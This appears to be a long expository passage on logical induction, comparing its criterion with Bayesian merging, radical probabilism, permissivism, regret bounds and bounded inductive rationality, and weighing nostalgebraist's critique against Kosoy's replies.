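Merging can also fail altogether if the condition about zeros isn't met. Suppose Clara is certain that the coin is fair. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss is still 0.5, and no further evidence will change it. If the coin really is fair, Anna's probability for the next toss will approach Clara's, but they will never agree about the long-run share of heads. Clara is certain that it will converge to exactly one half, while Anna, whose prior is spread evenly over all possible biases, gives that a probability of 0 after any number of tosses. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition about zeros is essentially necessary for merging in the strong sense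 of Blackwell and Dubins. Evidence therefore isn't guaranteed to bring reasoners into agreement if they disagree about what is possible.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the two will agree. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) stresses that, in its Bayesian reading, the theorem describes what one of the forecasters *believes* will happen. Boris is certain that his and Anna's forecasts will merge, but he may be wrong.

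Vovk avoids this by testing forecasters with bets, much as logical induction does. A simple example shows how betting can force agreement. Suppose Anna gives every event in a series a probability of 0.3, and Boris gives each 0.8. A gambler starts one fund with $1 to bet against Anna and another with $1 to bet against Boris. On each event, the gambler stakes all the money in both funds, betting as if the true probability were about 0.57. If the event happens, the fund against Anna grows by a factor of about 1.89 and the fund against Boris shrinks to about 0.71 of its size. If it doesn't happen, the fund against Anna shrinks to about 0.62 of its size and the fund against Boris grows by a factor of about 2.16. Either way, the product of the two funds grows by about 34%, so after 100 events at least one fund must contain more than $2 million. If the gambler can't get rich against either forecaster,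 then the two can't keep disagreeing by this much.

Two logical inductors can keep disagreeing, because a gambler who wants to exploit the disagreement may not know both forecasts in time to bet. In Garrabrant's example of the liar-like sentences, the traders of one inductor, Anna, don't have time to calculate the prices of the other, Boris, so the disagreement lasts.

The gambler also has to collect the winnings from each bet before placing the next, and a bet on an independent sentence never pays out. If Anna's price stays at 30 cents and the gambler may lose at most $1, the gambler can buy three and a third shares before having to stop, and is never more than $2.33 ahead in any plausible world.

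## The view that a standard need only be achievable and fruitful

Garrabrant and colleagues defend their criterion on the grounds that a program can meet it and that any reasoner who does so gains many other properties people had already wanted. They do not claim that it determines a single answer. They conclude that the criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" about logical facts with limited computing power.

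### Seventeen wanted properties

Nobody knew beforehand what would count as a solution to the problem of logical uncertainty, so Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had asked for. They designed their algorithm to have two of them and then proved that ten more follow.

| | Wanted property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a program can compute the probabilities | designed for |
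| 2 | the limiting beliefs are coherent | follows |
| 3 | beliefs are roughly coherent before the proofs arrive | follows |
| 4 | where nothing better is known, beliefs match how often similar claims are true | follows |
| 5 | beliefs are well calibrated | follows |
| 6 | no certainty without proof | follows |
| 7 | every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list has a positive probability | follows |
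| 8 | given enough time, predictions are as good as those of Solomonoff's prior, up to a constant factor | follows |
| 9 | conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | follows |
| 10 | the reasoner knows what it believes | follows |
| 11 | the reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | follows |
| 12 | nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | designed for |
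| 13 | seeing every instance of a general claim leads to certainty about the claim | fails |
| 14 | the method runs efficiently | fails |
| 15 | the reasoner can concentrate on the questions a decision depends on | fails |
| 16 | the reasoner gives sensible answers about impossible suppositions | unclear |
| 17 | a new theory gets credit for explaining old evidence | unclear |

Property 13 conflicts with properties 1 and 2, so no reasoner can have all 17. For example, Anna's price for the consistency of Peano arithmetic settles below $1, although she comes to believe every instance of it. LIA lacks properties 14 and 15 because it is extremely slow and has no way to choose what to work on next. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct LIA to work on it.

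Fermat's last theorem illustrates property 16. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if the theorem were false, a certain unusual kind of elliptic curve would exist. The theorem has since been proved, so its negation contradicts the axioms, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, including 1 = 2. The answer about the curve still seems better than 1 = 2. A logical inductor probably gives answers like the mathematician's until the deductive process rules out the theorem's negation, but Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved this.

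Property 17 concerns cases like Einstein's explanation of an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Logical inductors get better at finding patterns in old data, but they find them by trying every efficient method in turn, which explains little about how a scientist comes up with a theory.

### What the derived properties support

The ten derived properties are fairly good evidence for the criterion, because they come from different people with different concerns. The statistician Savage asked in 1967 for sensible odds on remote digits of pi, and the ban on certainty without proof goes back to Carnap. A single condition that yields both has some of the appeal of a physical theory that explains several unrelated facts. The list also includes properties that the algorithm lacks, so the people who compiled it did not simply choose the ones that suited them.

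Two things weaken this evidence. First, the theorems often guarantee less than was wished for. The strongest guarantee of calibration, for example, applies only if the share of true sentences converges. Garrabrant and colleagues say there is room to disagree about how well the algorithm does when a property holds only in the limit. Second, the ten results are not very independent, since most of the proofs describe a trader who would profit if the property failed, or rely on another result proved that way. The criterion rules out unlimited winnings for every efficient trader, so it was bound to imply whatever properties such traders can enforce. It is more surprising that one market can withstand all these traders at once, so the existence theorem arguably supports the criterion more than the number of properties does.

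Another difficulty is that any stricter standard also yields the ten properties. For example, Boris and infinitely many other markets meet the rule "be a logical inductor, and let your price for the consistency of Peano arithmetic settle at 10 cents". They are all calibrated, coherent in the limit and so on, because they are all logical inductors. The derivation therefore supports this peculiar rule just as strongly as it supports the original criterion. It can show that the criterion is strong enough to yield the ten properties, but not that the criterion needs no additions. The word "portion" in the conclusion is accurate, but the argument gives no estimate of how large the portion is.

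A standard's fruitfulness also depends on what other people can do with it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's prior. No program can compute that prior, but methods that work well in practice share its basic approach of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. They hope logical induction will also lead to practical methods, but call this an untested empirical question. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies two gaps that limit logical induction's use as a predictive theory: it gives no upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and no useful estimates of how much computation a task will take.

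### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Abram Demski, who has worked on logical uncertainty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, values logical induction for a different reason. He thinks it corrects a common view of how a rational person changes her beliefs. On that view, all learning is conditioning, which means that a person who learns E replaces her probability for H with the probability she previously gave to H supposing E. Her prior and her observations then determine everything she will ever believe, so the choice of prior is very important.

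There is a Dutch book argument for conditioning. Suppose Clara's conditional probability of rain if clouds appear is 0.7, but she would move to 0.9 on seeing clouds. A bookmaker who knows this buys a $1 ticket on rain from her for 70 cents, with the sale cancelled if the sky stays clear. If clouds appear, he sells the ticket back to her for 90 cents. A small side bet on a clear sky guarantees him a profit either way.

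The argument assumes that Clara becomes certain of some proposition, and that the bookmaker knows in advance how she will respond. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected both assumptions, in a view he called radical probabilism. Someone who sees a cloth by candlelight may become 80% confident that it is red without being certain of anything that would explain the 80%. If she thinks that 90% of the red cloths in the shop are silk, and that 30% of the others are, Jeffrey's rule gives silk a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which she becomes certain of the colour.

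Dropping the other assumption has larger consequences. If nobody can predict how a person will change her mind, no bookmaker can prepare bets against the change. Demski concludes that almost any single change of belief can be rational. This suits mathematics, where people often change their minds by thinking longer and can't say in advance what they will conclude.

Some patterns of change are still irrational. Beliefs must not swing back and forth forever, for the same reason that Anna's prices must not. They also must not drift in a direction the person herself expects. Suppose Clara gives a statement a probability of 0.5 today but expects to give it 0.7 tomorrow. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays $1 if the statement is true, and sell her, for 70 cents, a promise to pay whatever her price for the ticket is tomorrow. The next day he sells the ticket back to her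 at that price and uses the money to keep the promise, so he gains 20 cents whatever the price is.

Conditioning alone doesn't prevent beliefs from swinging endlessly. Suppose a coin is fair, but Clara is sure that it lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and she gives each possibility a probability of one half. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. When heads are ten ahead, the odds are 1,024 to 1, so she is 99.9% sure of two thirds. When tails are ten ahead, she is just as sure of one third. With a fair coin, both situations will almost certainly keep recurring forever, so she will keep swinging between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

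A defender of conditioning can reply that Clara should have included the fair coin in her prior. Demski answers that no reasoner can include everything, since the world is larger than the reasoner and contains others who may predict the reasoner and then do something else. He says he doesn't know who would win if one person kept inventing awkward sequences and another kept widening the prior to cover them. Still, the example shows that conditioning's good behaviour depends partly on what the prior includes, whereas the convergence of a logical inductor's prices does not.

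Jeffrey did not explain where unpredictable changes of belief come from or give an algorithm that produces them. Logical induction does both. In its algorithm, the changes come from traders gaining and losing money as theorems appear. Logical induction also gives a reason to want a theory like Jeffrey's, which he developed without considering logical uncertainty.

Demski adds that rational reasoners trust the continuation of their own thinking but need not trust anyone else's. A person can expect to improve her beliefs by thinking until tomorrow, yet refuse a drug that would replace them overnight. The logical induction criterion is more lenient, because it allows a market to follow Anna's program for a thousand days and Boris's from then on.

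### Disagreement by one's own standards

Permissivists in epistemology use a similar idea to answer White's charge that a belief is arbitrary if the same evidence would have permitted its opposite. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, holds that what a person should believe depends partly on the epistemic standards by which that person forms beliefs from evidence and which that person considers a good guide to the truth. Two palaeontologists can read the same papers about dinosaur extinction and rationally disagree because they weigh the findings differently. If uniqueness were true, there would be an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that someone must see before she may believe that all ravens are black. Schoenfield doubts that rationality could enable anyone to recognise such a number.

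She can also explain why a permissivist would refuse White's belief-producing pill. If the pill changes only the belief, the new belief may conflict with the standards the permissivist trusts. If it also changes the standards, it replaces them with ones the permissivist now trusts less. In both cases, the permissivist thinks that examining the evidence is more likely to lead to the truth.

An objector can still ask why she should trust her own standards over others that are equally rational. Ye (2019) reports the common complaint that appealing to standards only moves the arbitrariness from her beliefs to her standards. Schoenfield grants that there is no independent reason to trust one's own standards, but replies that a believer in uniqueness also has to rely on her standards to defend them. That seems right, though the believer in uniqueness doesn't have to say that the rival standards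 are just as rational. Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, thinks that Schoenfield's answer fails as it stands but that a different appeal to standards can succeed.

Thomas Kelly offered another explanation of rational disagreement in 2014, based on William James's remark that believers want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who cares more about avoiding errors will wait for stronger evidence. This best explains disagreements about whether to believe something outright. Two people can agree that a conjecture has a probability of 0.9, but only one of them may be willing to say she believes it. Kelly's explanation works less well for Anna and Boris, whose probabilities for the consistency of Peano arithmetic are 0.9 and 0.1.

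Mathematics is a hard case for permissivism because the evidence often entails the answer. In one of her own examples, Schoenfield supposes that only one response is rational when the evidence entails either a statement or its negation. Peano arithmetic entails the answer to every question about a particular digit of pi. If accepting the axioms counts as having that evidence, only one response to each such question is rational, and rationality again requires logical omniscience. Permissivists therefore have to count only finished calculations as evidence, as in the fairest version of Jaynes's demand. They can then allow Anna and Boris to disagree about a digit that neither has calculated.

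The consistency of Peano arithmetic does not follow from its axioms, but most mathematicians think the question has a true answer. Permissivists can accept this, since a rational belief can be false. But their test is too easy to pass. Boris passes it just by choosing a number, without weighing evidence as Schoenfield's palaeontologists did with fossils and rocks. He is 90% confident that a contradiction exists, so he is also 90% confident that his method has led him towards the truth on this question. If he had set his target probability for consistency at 0.9 instead, he would approve of his method just as much.

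For some independent sentences, such as certain claims about infinite sets, there may be no fact that makes either person wrong. Disagreement seems most harmless there, but "a good guide to the truth" then has no clear meaning, so the permissivist has to defend the disagreement on other grounds. Permissivism also applies to people who already have standards. A programmer choosing between Anna's algorithm and Boris's has not yet adopted either, and will choose by her own opinion about arithmetic.

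### The precedent of regret

A successful standard with many solutions already exists in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program makes a prediction, sees the result and predicts again. Suppose that every day a program picks one of *N* forecasters to follow, and each forecaster then receives a loss between 0 and 1. The program's regret after *T* days is the total loss from its picks minus the total loss of the single forecaster with the lowest total. The program has no regret if its average regret per day shrinks to zero or below, whatever the losses are. James Hannan showed in the 1950s that a program can achieve this if it chooses at random and the losses don't depend on that day's random choice.

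The method of exponential weights, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire called Hedge, follows each forecaster with a probability proportional to

e^(−η × the forecaster's total loss so far),

where η is a small positive number. If the programmer knows *T* and sets η to √(8 ln *N* / *T*), the expected regret is at most √(*T* ln *N* / 2).

In regret matching, due to the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, the program follows only forecasters whose total loss is lower than its own. It follows each with a probability proportional to the forecaster's lead, which is the difference between the two losses. (If no forecaster leads, the program may follow any of them.) Its expected regret is at most √(*TN*), which can be shown by bounding the sum of the squared leads. With these probabilities, each day's changes in the leads, weighted by the size of the leads, cancel out on average. Only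 the squares of the changes remain, and these add at most 1 per forecaster per day. After *T* days the expected sum is at most *TN*, so the expected value of the largest lead is at most √(*TN*).

With 10 forecasters and 10,000 days, these bounds are about 107 for exponential weights and 316 for regret matching, or 0.011 and 0.032 per day. The two methods can behave very differently on a given day. Suppose there are only two forecasters and, after 100 of the 10,000 days, one has lost 40, the other 50 and the program 45. Exponential weights then follows the better forecaster with 56% probability, while regret matching follows that forecaster with certainty.

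Researchers in online learning do not treat this disagreement as a fault in the definition. They have used the definition to prove results that hold for every method that meets it. For example, if two players using no-regret methods repeatedly play a game in which one wins what the other loses, their average winnings approach the value that game theory assigns to the game. Researchers have also proved that no method can make regret grow more slowly than √(*T* ln *N*) in the worst case. The theorems about all logical inductors are similar in kind to the result about games.

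Online learning is also a weaker precedent because researchers can rank its methods by their regret bounds, which users can calculate for a given number of days. The logical induction criterion provides no such number, since its guarantees hold only from some unknown day on. Having many solutions did little harm in online learning partly because regret bounds gave researchers a second way to choose among them.

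A fruitful standard can also lead to bad choices outside the problems it was made for. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a choice in which the rewards depend on the chooser's own probabilities. If *p* is the probability that an agent takes option A, then A pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and B always pays *p*/4 more than A. An agent that is certain to take A receives 3/4, but B would have paid 1, so its regret is 1/4. An agent that is certain to take B minimises its regret, which is zero because A would have paid the same, but it receives only 1/4, the lowest possible reward.

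### From beliefs to choices

Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a standard for choices that avoids this problem and that agents with limited computing power can meet. In their theory, partly inspired by logical induction, the only measure of an agent is the rewards it actually receives. They say that no theory could determine the odds at which people should bet on Goldbach's conjecture today, and that the realistic aim is an agent that learns to choose well in the long run.

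In each round the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rival program that recommends an option each round and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
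- If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have tested that hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit.

Suppose that each round offers a choice between a stated amount and a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the stated amount and promises exactly that. Because the reward always matches the promise, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least the stated amount. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same holds for any promise below one half. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of one half and the stated amount,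 and its average reward must be at least its average estimate in the long run. So in nearly all rounds, the agent must take the digit when the stated amount is below one half and the stated amount when it is above.

The promises are needed to make tests fair. Without them, an agent could test a good policy only in rounds where every option is poor, test a bad policy in rounds with rich options, and conclude that the bad policy is better.

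Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that runs an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account and bids what it promises, or its balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance, which could be 1/(*n* × *i*²) for hypothesis number *i* in round *n*. Since no account goes into debt, the agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the allowances paid out, which come to less than 24 over a million rounds. But each hypothesis receives an unlimited total over time. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis that never promises more than 1, that hypothesis must have lost all that money by promising too much in tests.

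This construction takes far less computation than LIA, because finding the highest bid is easier than searching for prices. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. It generally needs this extra time because, if it were only as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis but could never test it, since testing means taking the recommended option.

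Many agents meet the standard, because the allowances can follow other schedules, ties can be broken either way, and a different type of auction also works. These differences can matter a great deal when two such agents play each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players get 2/3 if they cooperate and 1/3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Each player can secure 1/3 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable pair of agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both more than that. One pair may cooperate in almost every round and get about 2/3 each. Another may cooperate in about a tenth of the rounds and get about 0.37 each. The standard does not favour either pair. Oesterheld and colleagues still find it attractive that cooperation is possible at all, because agents that minimise regret end up defecting.

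They leave open how often their agents will play each move in games where the usual solution is to choose at random. They also ask whether a modified criterion could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors achieve, and whether the theory can help people build better systems. They conjecture that logical inductors could be parts of their agents if the agents sometimes acted at random, but they are reluctant to make randomness a requirement of rational choice.

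## The view that the criterion is too weak to choose an algorithm

Regret bounds help a programmer choose between methods in online learning, but the logical induction criterion provides nothing similar. The blogger nostalgebraist based an objection on this in 2017. After someone linked to his post on a research forum, under the title *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, he defended it in the comments as IAFF User 240. He objected that knowing that an algorithm is a logical inductor "tells me nothing about its finite-time properties", but he didn't dispute the theorems or doubt that a program can meet the criterion.

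Taken literally, the view is correct. Anna can replace any finite number of a logical inductor's price lists with nonsense, and the resulting market still meets the criterion. Any record of prices that people see is finite, so nobody can tell from the record that a market fails the criterion, however bad the prices are.

### A day for each trader, but no day for all

The objection relies on a distinction between pointwise and uniform guarantees. Suppose a company owes $1 to each of infinitely many creditors and pays creditor number *k* on day *k*. Every creditor eventually receives the dollar. This guarantee is pointwise because the day may depend on the creditor. A uniform guarantee would need a single day by which the company has paid everyone, and no such day exists because on any given day the company has paid only finitely many creditors.

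Logical induction's guarantees are pointwise in the same sense, since each trader's opportunity to profit eventually shrinks to almost nothing. But the criterion doesn't identify even one opportunity that has shrunk this far by day 1,000. nostalgebraist illustrated this with TradingFirm, which adds traders one at a time. On day 1,000 of LIA, only the first 1,000 traders have influenced the prices. If trader number 5,000 is the one who would profit from the failure of some useful property, the property may already hold, but the proof doesn't imply that it does.

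Uniform guarantees are common in machine learning. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate rules for recognising spam is perfect. A rule that is wrong about more than 5% of emails has less than a 95% chance of classifying a random email correctly, so its chance of classifying 225 correctly in a row is below 1 in 100,000. There are fewer than 1,000 such rules, so the chance that any of them gets all 225 right is below 1%. A programmer can therefore calculate in advance that the same 225 emails are enough to test all the rules.

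### Newton's method and a list of fractions

nostalgebraist compared two ways of finding a root of a function, which is a number at which the function equals zero. One is Newton's method, which uses the slope of the function to improve each guess. To find the square root of 2, it replaces a guess *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.41667, then 1.4142157, and the fourth step is correct to 11 decimal places.

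The other method is to list all fractions in an arbitrary order, try one at each step, and keep the best so far. Some fractions are arbitrarily close to the root, and the method eventually tries every fraction, so it also converges. But the list may begin with a billion fractions larger than 100. He wrote that such a method is "trolling you by satisfying your technical criteria but not the intuitions behind them". Both methods meet a standard that requires only convergence, and he thought the logical induction criterion was such a standard.

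His other example was a version of LIA that stops adding traders at number 3↑↑↑3, which is a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion levels high. The proof that LIA can't be exploited requires every efficient trader to join eventually, so it doesn't apply to the altered program. Yet the two programs produce identical prices for longer than anyone could observe them. The guarantee therefore can't be the reason to expect those prices to be good, because removing it changes no price that anyone will see.

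Kosoy replied that the altered program keeps some of the original's properties, since the first 3↑↑↑3 traders still can't exploit it. If those traders include the one that keeps the prices of a certain sequence of theorems within a cent of $1, those prices still get that close. nostalgebraist answered that the published theorems cover infinitely many such properties, and that someone would still have to work out which finite selection remained.

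### Kosoy's defence of asymptotic results

Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) adapts the construction of LIA from logic to forecasting. A forecaster sees one observation after another and gives probabilities for the entire future, while gamblers bet against it. The forecaster "dominates" a gambler who can't make unlimited profits without risking unlimited debts. Kosoy proves that for any list of gamblers, even an infinite one, some forecaster dominates them all.

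She applies this result to environments too complicated to model in full. Suppose every second observation repeats the one before it, while the others follow no pattern the forecaster could learn. A dominant forecaster can learn the repetition without learning to predict anything else. More generally, if an environment fits one of the partial descriptions on a given list, the forecasts almost certainly approach that description. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, and nostalgebraist thought his objection applied to it too.

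Kosoy's first defence, in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, was that much of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results, which describe what happens as time or data grows without limit. Her example was choosing whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. This method approaches the best available rule if the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. The method is far too slow for neural networks, so engineers use gradient descent, which is quicker, without a full explanation of why it works. Kosoy expected that there would be efficient algorithms related to logical induction too.

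The example helps her less than it seems to, because the theory of VC dimension also gives a number of training examples that is enough, much as in the spam case. Her comparison with fitting a curve of unknown complexity is better. Structural risk minimisation tries straight lines, then parabolas, then more flexible curves, and requires more data to justify a more flexible choice. The amount of data required depends on which curve is right, and no amount is enough for every curve. Bayesian inference is similar, since a hypothesis with a tiny prior probability needs more evidence. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a million days, no reasoner can tell them apart before then.

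nostalgebraist replied that structural risk minimisation works well because it takes simple curves first. Some other order would also reach the right curve eventually, but it could be useless in practice. Kosoy answered that nothing in the mathematics makes that order special. It reflects an expectation that simple curves are more often right, and one could rank traders by simplicity for the same reason. The two nearly agree here, since both think that a good order matters in practice. The criterion accepts any order.

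Kosoy had a stronger answer to the comparison with Newton's method. It was far from obvious that a computable market could withstand every efficient trader, whereas anyone can see that trying every fraction will get close to a root. An existence theorem can be valuable even if the property it establishes is weak. She conceded that dominance alone is too weak in a relevant sense, and compared it to the merging of opinions, which Blackwell and Dubins also proved without a rate of convergence.

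### Why no single day can work

Another participant, who used the name identify, argued that nostalgebraist was asking for something impossible. Under a uniform guarantee, for example, there might be a day after which no efficient trader can increase its money by more than 1%. But a trader's program may contain facts that are hard to discover.

Suppose a calculation far too long for the market to carry out produces a six-digit code. There are a million possible codes, and if there is no basis for favouring any of them, the market prices each at about a millionth of a dollar. For every code there is a very short program that buys shares only in that code. All million programs are efficient, since each just reads a number written into it. One of them has the right code, and it multiplies its money by about a million when the deductive process publishes the answer. The market will always have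 calculations it hasn't done, so this can happen after any given day.

A millionth of a dollar was a sensible price for every code, and the winning trader was lucky, so it would be odd to call the market's prices a mistake. A market that no efficient trader could beat in this way would need the answers to all such calculations in advance, which is close to the logical omniscience that the criterion was meant to avoid.

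identify also thought that a guarantee for each trader separately is worth more than it sounds. One trader can look for incoherent prices among a growing set of sentences, or search for proofs by several strategies at once. For any finite list of traders, pointwise guarantees do provide a common day, namely the latest of their individual days, although the criterion doesn't say when that is.

nostalgebraist drew the opposite conclusion from the same impossibility. Garrabrant and colleagues had introduced efficiently computable traders and the goal of not being exploited by them, so critics could question those concepts as well as the theorems. If the concepts permit a weak result and make the most obvious stronger one impossible, he thought, they may be the wrong concepts. This doesn't quite follow, because identify had suggested a different way to strengthen the result. Instead of asking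 when a trader's winnings stop, one can ask how large they can become, and let the answer depend on the trader.

### How much one trader can win

LIA has a limit of this second kind. This limit follows from the proofs in the 2016 paper, although the paper doesn't state it. Kosoy gave a general formula for her forecasters.

The derivation needs three facts about LIA. TradingFirm includes trader *k* with budget *b* at a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The firm's other members can lose at most $2 between them. And MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1. Let *G* be the amount that this version of the trader has won by some day, in some plausible world. Even if the other members have lost all they can, the firm's total must stay below $1, so

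*G* / 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ − 2 < 1,

and therefore *G* < 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.

If a trader is never down by as much as *b* dollars, Budgeter leaves the trader's orders unchanged, and the limit applies to all the trader's own winnings from day *k* on. With a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144 for trader 10 and about $6.6 trillion for trader 40.

The order of the list is arbitrary, so a programmer can move trader 40 to first place, which lowers its limit from $6.6 trillion to $12. The 39 traders that were ahead of it each move down one place, which doubles their limits, so trader 10's rises to $12,288. Both versions of LIA are logical inductors.

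The limits also restrict how often a price can be wrong. Suppose a trader starts on the day the deductive process publishes a certain theorem, and buys one share of it whenever the price is 90 cents or less. (Its orders shrink gradually to zero between 90 and 91 cents, to keep them continuous.) Because the theorem has already been published, the trader cannot lose, and it gains at least 10 cents from each full share. Once this trader has joined, the price can be 90 cents or less on at most 120 days if the trader is first on the list, 61,440 days if it is tenth, and about 66 trillion days if it is fortieth. At one price list per real day, 66 trillion days would be about 180 billion years.

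These figures are upper limits and may be far above what a trader would win, because other traders also want to buy a proven theorem for 90 cents, and some may be higher on the list. The limits also don't fix when the errors happen. A price could be wrong on 60 days, be accurate for a billion, and then be wrong on 60 more.

The weights matter as much as the order, and they need not halve from one trader to the next. If the factor for trader *k* is 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) instead of 1/2ᵏ, the factors still add up to 1, so the other members' losses still can't exceed $2 and the proof still works. Kosoy's construction uses similar weights, which shrink with the square of a gambler's place on the list. With the factor 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) and a budget of $1, the limits are as follows.

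| Place on the list | Limit if weights halve | Limit with slower-shrinking weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $12 |
| 2 | $24 | $36 |
| 10 | $6,144 | $660 |
| 40 | $6.6 trillion | $9,840 |

The change is slightly worse for the traders in second, third and fourth place, but it greatly improves the limits from fifth place on. This is a reason to prefer one logical inductor to another, but it comes entirely from choices the criterion leaves open.

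No similar limit can hold for all logical inductors. In Anna's million days of nonsense, "1+1=2" costs 2 cents. A trader that buys one share a day wins $980,000 once the theorem is published, and it would win more if the nonsense lasted longer. So the limits come from LIA's construction rather than from the criterion. They also hold in the version that stops at trader 3↑↑↑3, for every trader that has joined by then.

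### A bound at every finite time

Kosoy guessed in the forum discussion that someone would prove a limit on a forecaster's cumulative errors, similar to a regret bound. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a prior related to Solomonoff's.

The predictor in this result relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same device. It may answer at random where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. If a rival can calculate its forecasts from the predictor's by a rule *K* bits long, then the probability the rival gave to the sequence so far is never more than 2ᴷ⁺ᶜ times the probability the predictor gave to it, where *C* is the same for all such rivals.

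For example, if every second bit repeats the one before, a rival can predict the repeated bits with certainty and copy the predictor's forecasts for the others. The rival's advantage never shrinks, and it at least doubles whenever the predictor gives a repeated bit a probability of one half or less. If *K* + *C* is 20, the predictor can give a repeated bit such a low probability at most 20 times, however long the sequence is and however irregular the other bits are.

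The guarantee still doesn't determine when those 20 failures occur, and no ordinary program can compute the predictor. But the guarantee holds on day 10 as well as in the limit, and it is much stronger for rules with short descriptions. Like LIA's limits, it depends on the weight the predictor gives each rival.

Mathematicians also want explicit numbers in related problems. Levine describes a program that cooperates with another if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, but how large it must be is an open question. Levine writes that an explicit answer would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". LIA's limits are explicit in this sense, though they are often enormous.

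### No computable waiting time

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every sentence, how long a programmer should wait before trusting that sentence's price, whichever logical inductor she uses.

Suppose a program could take any sentence and any tolerance and return a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, its price stays within that tolerance of $1. For a tolerance of 1 cent, the program might return day 5,000. If the price on day 6,000 were then 97 cents, the sentence could not be a theorem.

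This would make it possible to test any sentence with two searches. The first looks for a proof, and the second looks through all tolerances and days for a price too low for a theorem. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. A logical inductor's prices approach $1 only for theorems, so if the sentence isn't a theorem, its price will eventually stay too low for a small enough tolerance, and the second search will succeed. One of the two searches always succeeds, so together they would decide whether any sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do.

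Another commenter, Alex, concluded from a similar argument that nobody can, even in principle, run a logical inductor long enough to trust that its probabilities are reasonably accurate. Alex compared logical induction to an exponential-time algorithm for a problem known to have no fast solution, where the existence of the slow algorithm is no reason to expect a practical one.

The proof shows only that no single method can calculate the waiting time for every sentence, but a method can still work for some. For a particular digit of pi, a programmer can calculate a day by which the deductive process will have published the answer. She can then use the limits on winnings to bound the number of later days on which LIA's price is badly wrong.

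The same obstacle affects much simpler reasoners. For example, there is no computable limit on how long to wait for a program that gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, because such a limit would reveal whether a proof exists. Since the obstacle applies to every logical inductor and to this program, it can't help anyone choose among them.

Alex's argument is more damaging to the hope that the criterion's other theorems guarantee good prices before those prices reach their limits. Prices can be well calibrated before then, for example, but the theorem on calibration also takes effect only eventually, and the criterion puts no bound on how long that takes.

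### Passing the test and performing well

None of the replies shows that the criterion alone guarantees good behaviour on any particular day. The limits on winnings come close to what nostalgebraist wanted, but they depend on the order and weights of the traders, which supports his diagnosis. Kosoy makes the same point in conceding that dominance is too weak by itself.

nostalgebraist allowed that the criterion might be useful as a sanity check, which a good algorithm should pass even if some bad ones pass too. He wasn't confident even of this, because an algorithm might have to fail the test in order to work well or quickly in the time available. It is easy to construct a program that fails without being any worse in practice. Let it copy LIA until day 3↑↑↑3 and then price every sentence at 50 cents forever. A trader who keeps buying "1+1=2" from that day on will exploit it, so it isn't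 a logical inductor, but nobody will ever see a price that differs from LIA's. Anna's market with a million days of nonsense is a logical inductor, and anyone who needs an answer this century would be better off with the program that fails.

Kosoy's objection leaves the existence theorem intact, and the theorem remains a substantial discovery. Before 2016, nobody had shown that a computable reasoner could have all these long-run properties together. Some of the criterion's weakness is also unavoidable, because no reasoner can satisfy a single deadline for all efficient traders. But the criterion alone gives no reason to run one logical inductor instead of another.

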